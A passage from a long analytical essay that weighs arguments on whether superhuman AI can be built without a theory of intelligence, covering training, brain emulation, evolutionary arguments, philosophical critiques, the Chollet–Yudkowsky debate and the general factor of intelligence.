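In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued that training and search beat hand design in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, cited four cases. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, successful Go programs also used massive search, and they learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features with networks that learn their own.

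He thought researchers repeated the mistake because building in knowledge always helps at first. Later it makes progress level off and gets in the way of methods that could use more computation. He also thought the contents of minds were endlessly complex, so engineers should "build in only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". If he is right, researchers who followed the Dartmouth conjecture were trying to describe the wrong thing. They could describe how a machine should learn without specifying what it should learn.

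Some of Sutton's examples are less clear-cut than he suggests. He acknowledges that learning played little part in Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program. Its designers chose the thousands of features it used to judge positions, with help from grandmasters. Modern vision networks also have some human insight built in. Many use convolution, which applies the same small detector at every point in an image, because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. In his reply, *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that such designs had only moved the human ingenuity elsewhere. He added that a method's cost should include the people who design its network and prepare its data.

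The lesson may also hold only for some problems. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, grants that scale has kept winning but asks where its success ends. The answer may depend on how quickly results can be scored. In Sutton's four cases, a program can quickly tell whether it succeeded, such as by winning a game or transcribing a word correctly, so it can practise millions of times. Nobody can score a foreign policy or a new theory of physics so quickly, and methods that depend on a score should have more trouble there.

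Since Sutton wrote, training has continued to extend what machines can do. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% at release. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard harness, the hand-written program that passes information to a model and carries out its moves.

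The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context during a game. People therefore still design some of the parts that matter. They write the harness, choose the model's tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, and give it files for notes. These parts are separable in the simple sense that an engineer can replace one without retraining the model. Building them requires knowing how files and calculators work, and some experience of where models go wrong.

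### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would avoid both design and training. If every artificial neuron responded to its inputs as the original neuron does, and the connections were right, the whole should behave like the original brain even if nobody could explain why. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

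A complete wiring diagram was enough to run *Donkey Kong* on the simulated processor that Jonas and Kording studied, because engineers already knew how its transistors behaved. The chip therefore seems to be a limited precedent for simulating a brain. Neurons come in many kinds, and a map of their connections, called a connectome, leaves out much of what determines how they respond.

Researchers have had the longest to try emulating *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome, the map of its neural connections, in 1986, after about 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through electron microscope images. Forty years later, nobody has produced a faithful emulation. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulated neurons send signals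 to the body and receive no sensory signals back. Researchers have measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, the molecular gates that control a neuron's electrical activity, so the project borrowed values from other species.

Even a perfect connectome would not show where all the signals go. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in living worms and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Newer models of the worm do better. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, includes sensation and reproduces the worm's zigzag path, but this is a small part of what worms do, since they also learn, sleep and search for food.

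Fruit flies have provided the best evidence that wiring matters. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole brain of an adult fly. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that they gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant, which they found by trial and error. This crude model still predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. A model of the fly's visual system, published the same year, predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different sights, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. Its builders took the wiring from the connectome and used training to estimate the properties they couldn't measure. One of them, Jakob Macke, told Michigan Public (2024) that the connectome shows how information could flow between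 two points but not which route it takes.

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, announced that it had uploaded a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a simulated body and planned to emulate a mouse within two years. The brain model was based on Shiu's. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes Eon's own description of some links between brain and body as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand" and of the visual system in its video as "somewhat decorative".

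Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed that a simulated fly can walk without a copy of a fly's brain. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes how her team attached a simulated fly's body to a worm's connectome. After training, the simulated fly walked like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the walking must have come from the training rather than the worm's wiring. A model's ability to make a fly's body walk is therefore poor evidence that it copies the fly's brain well.

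The maps are still improving quickly. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's complete brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. The nerve cord carries commands to the body, so researchers no longer have to guess at that part of the link between brain and body. Hobbyists soon made demonstrations in which the map appeared to play video games, but Mineault found that most of them did not use the fly's own wiring all the way from sensation to movement. The one in which a fly played a rhythm game was overtrained on a single song.

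Mammals are much harder. The largest detailed map of a mouse's brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a person's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace. Computing power is less of an obstacle. A single recent chip is fast enough to run simple models of all the neurons in a mouse, though it has less than a third of the memory needed.

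A deeper problem is recording brain activity. Researchers can take as long as they like to map a dead brain, but they have to record from a living one while it works. In mice, they can follow about a million neurons at once, or roughly 1% of the brain's total. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to study worms, flies and fish until they can infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, then apply this to larger brains. Engineers can copy a brain without a theory of intelligence, but they need a theory of neurons, and nobody knows yet how detailed it has to be.

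### What evolution shows

Hans Moravec argued in the 1970s that because evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. He compared this to birds showing that heavy things could fly. The philosopher David Chalmers later gave a more formal version of the argument. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) divide it into two arguments with different weaknesses.

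Engineers could build intelligence without understanding it by rerunning evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons at any time, most of them in insects. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need 10^25 × 10^9 × 1,000 = 10^37 operations per second. The most detailed models would raise this to 10^44. (Shulman and Bostrom give 10^31 as the low end of their range, but the least demanding method they mention reduces the computation by a factor of only 1,000, which gives 10^34.) The fastest computer of 2012 performed 10^16 operations per second. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, since evolution also selected for other traits, such as immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could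 not say whether this would save five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

The other argument is that the problem can't be very hard if a blind process solved it. Its flaw is less obvious. We can't tell from the fact that we evolved how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, exactly as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere.

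Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random person among those who exist. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your existence as evidence for possibilities with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number, so once you see it, the two are equally likely.

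The self-indication assumption makes it overwhelmingly more likely that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. This holds almost regardless of what biologists find, which many people consider a reason to distrust the assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence doesn't settle how easily intelligence evolves, so we need other evidence.

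Some of that evidence comes from animals outside our line of descent. An observer's own ancestors must have evolved every ability that intelligence requires, but nothing guarantees that other animals did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses and crows each evolved good memories and tool use independently. Evolution therefore probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals. It might still have needed luck to produce the first nervous system, which all these animals inherited, or to get from a crow's intelligence to ours.

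Other evidence comes from timing. Suppose intelligence required *n* hard steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce us and should stay habitable for about 1.1 billion more. Among planets that produce intelligence, the share that do so at least this early is (4.5/5.6)^*n*. This is about a fifth for seven steps, but about three in ten billion for a hundred. We therefore probably did not depend on hundreds of lucky steps, though the calculation puts no limit on how unlikely any single step was.

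Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't defeat it. They also point out that the argument assumes engineers can solve whatever problems evolution could, and that evolution can't provide evidence for this assumption. Training AI models has since provided some evidence. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Rerunning evolution with the simplest model of neurons would take about 3 × 10^44, so training reached many human abilities with about 19 orders of magnitude fewer operations. But GPT-4 learned from text written by people, who are themselves a product of evolution.

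### What is lost without understanding

The argument for superintelligence does not depend on people being able to understand intelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares say this of their own version. Anyone who relies on training must instead assume that more computation, more data and better methods will keep improving the results.

When engineers build a system without understanding it, the most serious loss is the ability to predict what it will do. A designer can use theory to work out how a bridge will behave under a load that no bridge has ever carried. Someone who knew the original person would have a fair idea of how a faithful emulation would act. Engineers who have trained a system have neither a theory of it nor an original to compare it with, so they have to test it.

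Engineers can predict some aspects of a model's performance before they finish training it. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it forecast how accurately the model would predict a body of computer code, using models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a test of judging whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its outcome. GPT-4 reversed that trend, and the forecasts of overall accuracy did not predict the reversal.

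Tests can also miss what a system depends on. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used artificial selection to evolve an electronic circuit that could distinguish two musical tones using a small corner of a programmable chip. Some cells affected the circuit's performance even though they had no connection to the signal's path. When he loaded the same design into another part of the chip, it worked less well because it relied on physical quirks of the corner where it had evolved. Earlier tests hadn't revealed this because they had all taken place in that corner.

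A system far more capable than people would make this problem worse. Engineers could not test it in advance on every task that matters, and on some tasks they might not be able to tell whether its answer was right. They would be using tests that people can grade to predict its behaviour on work beyond human ability.

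## Could intelligence be too interconnected to engineer?

Engineers don't need a theory of intelligence to train a machine or copy a brain. Several critics reply that neither method will work because intelligence is too entangled, either internally or with the world around it, to reproduce. Some deny that intelligence can be decomposed, and others deny that it can be engineered. One expects machines to surpass individual people but not to rapidly outpace civilisation.

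### Any belief can bear on any other

Jerry Fodor held that a module must work independently of the rest of the mind, and he thought perception met this standard. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he pointed to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has tails. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor's term for this independence was "encapsulation". An encapsulated module can use only its own small store of information, whatever else the person knows.

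Fodor argued that general thought can draw on anything a person knows. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who plays chess, works out why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later uses the event in a novel. The explanation might lie in the last move, a remark at breakfast or a message on the opponent's phone, and nobody could list all the possibilities in advance. Fodor made the same point about science, where botany could bear on astronomy if someone found a connection. Fusa Miyake and colleagues found such a connection in 2012, when they discovered a jump in radioactive carbon from the years 774 and 775 in the rings of Japanese cedars. Most researchers now attribute the jump to an enormous solar storm.

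This creates the problem of relevance, which is how a thinker can find the few beliefs that matter without checking them all. Someone with only 300 beliefs could combine them in 2^300 ways, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem in 1984 with a robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room containing a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. This one proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about the turning of the wheels when the bomb goes off. A third robot, built to ignore irrelevant consequences, spends its time listing the thousands it has decided to ignore.

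In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor concluded that the computational theories of his day could explain modules but not general thought. He denied that general thought can be decomposed and doubted that anyone understood it, but he offered no proof that people could never build it.

Peter Carruthers defended the opposite view, massive modularity, in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006). He argued that the whole mind consists of modules, partly because evolution builds complex things from stable subassemblies, as in Simon's watchmaker parable. To make room for flexible thought, he relaxed Fodor's definition so that a module may draw on any belief, as long as it consults only a few at a time. People can do this with crude rules, such as Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein's "take the best". To guess which of two cities is larger, you consider one clue at a time, starting with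 the most reliable, and stop at the first that favours either city. Almost anything could be a clue, but you rarely need more than two or three. Carruthers thought modules then combine their results by broadcasting them to one another, often as inner speech.

Fodor had already raised a difficulty for views of this kind, using the module that Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit without giving what they owe in return. Before such a module can start, something has to recognise that the situation involves an exchange, and doing so may depend on anything the person knows. Broadcasting helps, because every module can respond to whatever it recognises, but something still has to select what to broadcast. Carruthers's looser modules are also less useful to an engineer, because nobody can fully test a part outside the system if it can draw on any belief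 in the system.

Language models deal with relevance in another way. For each token they process, they calculate how much to draw on every earlier token in the text, a step called attention. A text of 100,000 tokens has about five billion pairs of tokens, which a computer can handle. Repeating the step over dozens of layers lets the model combine many pieces of information without trying every combination. The model learns what counts as relevant during training, so nobody has to write the rules. The problem is therefore not too large for a computer just because anything might be relevant.

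The solution is imperfect. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five from the last day are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. OpenAI's o1-preview, which did best, still lost about 17 percentage points of accuracy. The models tested are two years old, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

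Models also have trouble connecting facts they learned in training, as opposed to facts in the current text. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Attention doesn't help, because it compares pieces of the current text, and the missing fact is somewhere in the connection strengths. This is close to Fodor's worry about beliefs that should bear on each other and don't.

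His argument is still a good reason to doubt that engineers could design general reasoning one part at a time. It fits well with the brain's multiple-demand network, which takes part in nearly every difficult task. The argument is a much weaker objection to training, which doesn't require separate parts.

### Can mathematics capture a complex system?

Landgrebe and Smith deny that human-level intelligence can be engineered. They argue that human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, and that mathematics can model such systems only partly and for limited purposes. Computers can only run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer can do everything a mind does.

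In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) describe a complex system as one whose parts keep changing how they affect each other, whose behaviour depends on context, and through which energy constantly flows. They put most weight on a further property, which is that such systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic system, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances.

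Averaged over all possible players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the rounds multiplies their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the difference.

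Landgrebe and Smith think that applying machine learning to human life involves a similar mistake. Training reduces a model's average error on a sample of past cases. Statistical theory guarantees that the model will do well on future cases only if they come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as they did in the sample. People keep creating situations that have never occurred before, so the guarantee does not apply.

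They are right about the guarantee, but a system can work well without one. A human driver who has never seen a mattress on the motorway has no guarantee of reacting properly either. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code can simulate it exactly, so it shows how an average can mislead but not that a non-ergodic system is impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is far simpler than a real complex system.

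The best-known reply to their book is that people can build things they cannot model. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) notes that Landgrebe and Smith count steam engines and computers among the systems that nobody can fully analyse, yet engineers build both. He adds that a machine only has to perform within the range of human ability, not copy a particular brain, and that people themselves get by on incomplete models of the world.

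Rapaport also distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". It could mean that mathematicians don't yet have a method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method is possible. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second, and compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But perpetual motion would violate known physical laws, and they identify no law that AGI would violate. They cite the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to show that mathematics won't advance far enough. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus.

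Landgrebe and Smith reply that building a system by training still involves modelling, because a trained network is itself a model, even though nobody wrote it down. They conclude that training does not escape the limits of mathematics. They accept that language models capture part of a complex system, such as most of the rules of syntax, but deny that any model could capture the whole. They think copying a brain fails for the same reason. An exact simulation would need the starting state of some 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure. Even with that information, it would reproduce only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment.

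That last demand is too strong. A person's life is also only one course of events, and nobody needs to predict the environment perfectly to think. A copy also may not have to include every particle. Neuroscientists don't yet know how much detail matters, but a brain keeps working while its molecules move about at random, so most of their exact positions probably don't matter.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system, since intoxication and psychiatric illness disturb thought even though most of the brain still works. If so, intelligence would be indecomposable as well. But alcohol reaches the entire brain, so drunkenness cannot show what happens when one part fails. Patients such as S.A. and P.R. are better evidence. They lost most of their language but could still judge whether pictured events were plausible, which suggests that some intelligent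 behaviour does not require the whole system.

The dispute is therefore about what brains have that computers lack. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. They define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to new situations without any preparation, and they say that brains have this ability. But they do not identify a physical process that gives brains this ability and that no program could imitate well enough.

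Landgrebe and Smith do predict that models will fail on tests that developers keep secret, renew constantly and cannot optimise for. They argue that high scores on older tests partly reflect leaked answers. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, after finding that models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. Its auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems they examined. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a bad test does not show that an ability is missing.

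The games of ARC-AGI-3 are closer to the test Landgrebe and Smith want, because the games used for official scores are not public. The best score rose from almost nothing to more than half in about six months, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI generally cannot cope with anything absent from its training. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that ordinary life lacks the fixed rules of a game. They are right that good results on past cases do not guarantee good results in a changed world, but they have not shown that AGI is impossible.

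### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

In 1989, George Cybenko and others proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Defenders of neural networks often cite this theorem to argue that if intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem doesn't show that training could find that network.

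Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that training a machine to behave like a person is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of time is enough. For a problem of size 100, a method that needs *n*² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that needs 2^*n* takes about 10^30. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so they accept that a machine could think in principle.

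They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. Her examples contain no errors or bias. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and some program short enough to fit in her computer's memory is certain to do the job. She has to find a program *A* for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

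Here *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* binary digits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of things a person might do in that situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a humanlike behaviour at random. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If people might do any of 10 things out of a possible 100, guessing succeeds 10% of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², Dr Ingenia's program has to succeed only 10.01% of the time. Her method may also fail on most attempts, if it works often enough for repeated tries to be practical.

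The proof relies on a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. You receive example inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her task. You could give it the labelled examples as if they were situations and behaviours, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If any of them beat guessing, a short program for predicting the labels must exist. If none did, it almost certainly doesn't. This would solve Hirahara's puzzle quickly, so if the puzzle is intractable, Dr Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

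Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that dividing intelligence up would not help, even if it had parts, because either making the parts or assembling them would take too long. If engineers could quickly model each human ability and quickly join the models, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which would contradict the theorem.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) shows that the theorem does not establish the claim. Dr Ingenia is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives her method examples from Hirahara's puzzle, which need not resemble anything people do. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every possible source of examples, which computer scientists already knew. A method might fail on Hirahara's examples and still work on human ones.

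Guerzhoy shows what goes wrong in the proof by applying it to a different task. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for photographs", the same proof would imply that learning to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a collection of pictures, is intractable, yet neural networks have been doing this since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues do limit the examples to those that a reasonably fast process could generate. But such a process can also produce encrypted messages, which look random to anyone without the key. Human behaviour has far more structure. Chess players follow the rules, for example, and people seldom write strings of random letters. A learning method can use this kind of structure, as convolution does in image networks.

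The same distinction applies to other hard problems. No known fast method can decide, for every list of logical conditions, whether all of them can be true together, but the problem is easy if each condition involves only two statements. To repair the theorem, someone would have to define human behaviour precisely and prove that it is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy considers a possible route based on people's ability to follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including some whose results don't reveal how they work. But it isn't clear that people follow arbitrary procedures, and examples that included the written steps might be easy to learn from.

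He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Language models are some evidence that much of it is, since writing is a human behaviour and the models predict the next word far better than someone picking words at random. Van Rooij and colleagues expect such successes not to carry over to more complex situations. Their theorem is about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so success at one size could not refute it.

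Even a repaired theorem would not rule out building a system that outperforms people without imitating them, as Deep Blue did at chess, because the theorem concerns Dr Ingenia's task of matching what people do. Van Rooij and colleagues deny that human-level intelligence can be engineered in practice, but so far their theorem does not support this. Their point that something can be possible in principle and still take too long to build is more convincing.

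### Minds that need bodies

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in the 1960s, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that researchers had misunderstood knowledge. He thought most human skill depends on bodily and social experience rather than on a set of facts and rules. Someone who recognises a chair relies on knowing what it is like to have a back that tires and knees that bend, and on having grown up among people who sit on chairs. A programmer who tried to list all this as facts would need more facts to specify when each one applied, and those would need more facts in turn, without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid Fodor's problem of relevance because their bodies, needs and habits make some things stand out before they start to reason.

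This argument was against decomposing intelligence into explicit rules, and the history of expert systems and Cyc largely supports it. Dreyfus was less sure about neural networks, which need no rules. In 1992 he suggested that a network would have to share human needs and have something like a human body to generalise from examples as people do.

Language models have weakened that suggestion. They have no bodies or needs, yet they can explain what happens to a rubber band in a hot car, because they learned from people who have bodies and wrote down much of what they noticed. Landgrebe and Smith reply that practical intelligence operates below the level of consciousness, so nobody could ever supply the data to train it. But a machine can collect such data by acting. Driving was one of Dreyfus's favourite examples of a skill that experts cannot put into words, and driverless taxis now carry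 passengers in several cities. Household robots are still clumsy. Some skills seem to require a body, or at least a record of what bodies do, but engineers can build bodies.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on culture and tools

In 2017 François Chollet, who later devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, extended the argument from the body to culture in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In it he argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would quickly improve itself far beyond them. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes and answers the essay passage by passage.

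Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He argued that human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky replied that the theorem counts worlds without any pattern equally with worlds like ours. He illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

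(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Before any tosses, the first rule estimates the probability of heads as 1/2. After 150 heads and 75 tails, its estimate is 151/227, or about two thirds. A rival rule that always gives 73% does slightly better if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but badly if it lands heads 7% of the time. The first rule soon adapts to either coin, so it is more general in a useful sense. A person is more general still and would notice the pattern heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, which the rule would treat as a coin that lands heads a third of the time. All of these methods depend on the past being some guide to the future, as it is in our world.

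The no free lunch theorem fails as an objection for much the same reason as the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues. Both theorems concern all possible problems, but an engineer has to solve only the ones that occur in the real world.

Chollet's better argument was that intelligence depends on culture. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing or mathematics to work with. He concluded that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. In his view, civilisation as a whole solves hard problems, and an AI would be one more part of it.

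Yudkowsky answered that a species can come to depend on anything its surroundings always provide. The visual cortex does not develop properly without light, but that does not mean light contains the instructions for seeing. Similarly, children's need for company does not show how much of their intelligence comes from it. He also pointed to Go, where people had built up knowledge over centuries. AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

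Learning to do science differs from learning Go more than Yudkowsky allowed. He saw no sharp line between the two, but a program can score a game at once, while a machine studying a disease has to wait for the results of experiments. Language models support Chollet more strongly than AlphaGo Zero counts against him, because they get most of their abilities from what people have written. But they also show that one machine can absorb far more of a culture than any person could, so depending on culture need not limit a machine to human-level intelligence.

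Chollet also argued that if intelligence were what mattered, people with extraordinary IQs would already have extraordinary power. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are too alike for this to show what a much greater intelligence could do. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so evolution could hardly favour the combination. He concluded that complex mental machinery must be nearly universal within a species, and that a genius therefore has much the same brain as everyone else. Similarly, the failure of even the cleverest chimpanzees to build a rocket was no evidence that humans couldn't.

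In response to the claim that civilisation is the real problem-solver, Yudkowsky cited a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who voted online on each move. Ability does not grow in proportion to the number of brains, because people exchange ideas slowly through speech and writing. The game is modest evidence, since Kasparov said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game, and his opponents did not divide the work as scientists do.

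They also disagreed about how fast self-improving systems advance. Chollet held that such systems run into bottlenecks, so science advances at a steady rate even though the number of scientists keeps growing. He thought a mind with smarter parts would likewise have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky agreed that recent progress in physics and medicine looked roughly steady, but blamed human institutions. He pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks, and argued that if the difficulty of coordination cancelled the benefit of better parts, humans could not be much smarter than chimpanzees. The economy's growth does refute Chollet's claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially. But that growth came from many people across a whole civilisation removing many bottlenecks, which is the sort of progress Chollet expected AI to contribute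 to.

Chollet thought intelligence could be engineered, and expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI eventually. He denied only that such an AI could then pull far ahead on its own. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to reject the idea that human variation or human culture sets a ceiling on machine intelligence. He did not show how fast a machine could make progress, because that depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for results. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but still ran their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might speed up only fiftyfold.

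## Is intelligence one quantity that a machine could have more of?

Step 5 of the argument from parts is that artificial minds could far exceed human ones. "Exceed" suggests that intelligence is an amount, like weight. Psychologists have tried to measure that amount for more than a century, and researchers now apply the same statistical methods to language models. Some critics of superintelligence reply that minds differ in too many ways for anyone to rank them on a single scale.

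### Why test scores rise together

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Similarly, adults with large vocabularies tend to have good memories and to be good at imagining how a shape would look from another side. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The average correlation between two tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024).

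The general factor, or *g*, is the single dimension that best summarises these correlations. The simplest way to find it is called principal component analysis:

1. Convert each person's score on each test into a distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. Every test then has a variance (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 1.
2. Give each test a weight, and add up each person's weighted scores.
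3. Choose the weights that spread people's totals as widely as possible, with the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1.

The variance of the totals, divided by the number of tests, is the share of all the variation that the factor covers. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the best weights are equal and the share is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If ten tests all correlate at 0.45, their first principal component explains (1 + 9 × 0.45) / 10, or about 51%, of the variance in scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would explain 10%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the usual figure for real tests taken by people is 40 to 60%. It also reports that general factors drawn from quite different sets of tests have correlated with each other above 0.95, and that *g* helps to predict performance at school and at work.

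The remaining half or so of the variation also has a pattern. Someone who is good at one memory test is usually better at other memory tests than their general score would suggest. The most widely used description of this pattern is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. It puts *g* at the top, about 16 broad abilities in the middle, and many narrow ones, such as recalling a string of digits, at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, short-term memory, visual processing and speed. Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten components of AGI on this model.

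An IQ score estimates *g* by giving a person's position among other people, not an amount like weight. The average is 100 and each standard deviation is 15 points, so about one person in 740 would score 145 or higher. An IQ of 200 would mean about one in 76 billion, which is more people than are alive. Nobody could check a prediction that a machine will have an IQ of 6,000, because the scale is defined by human scores and has no meaning so far beyond them.

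### One factor without one cause

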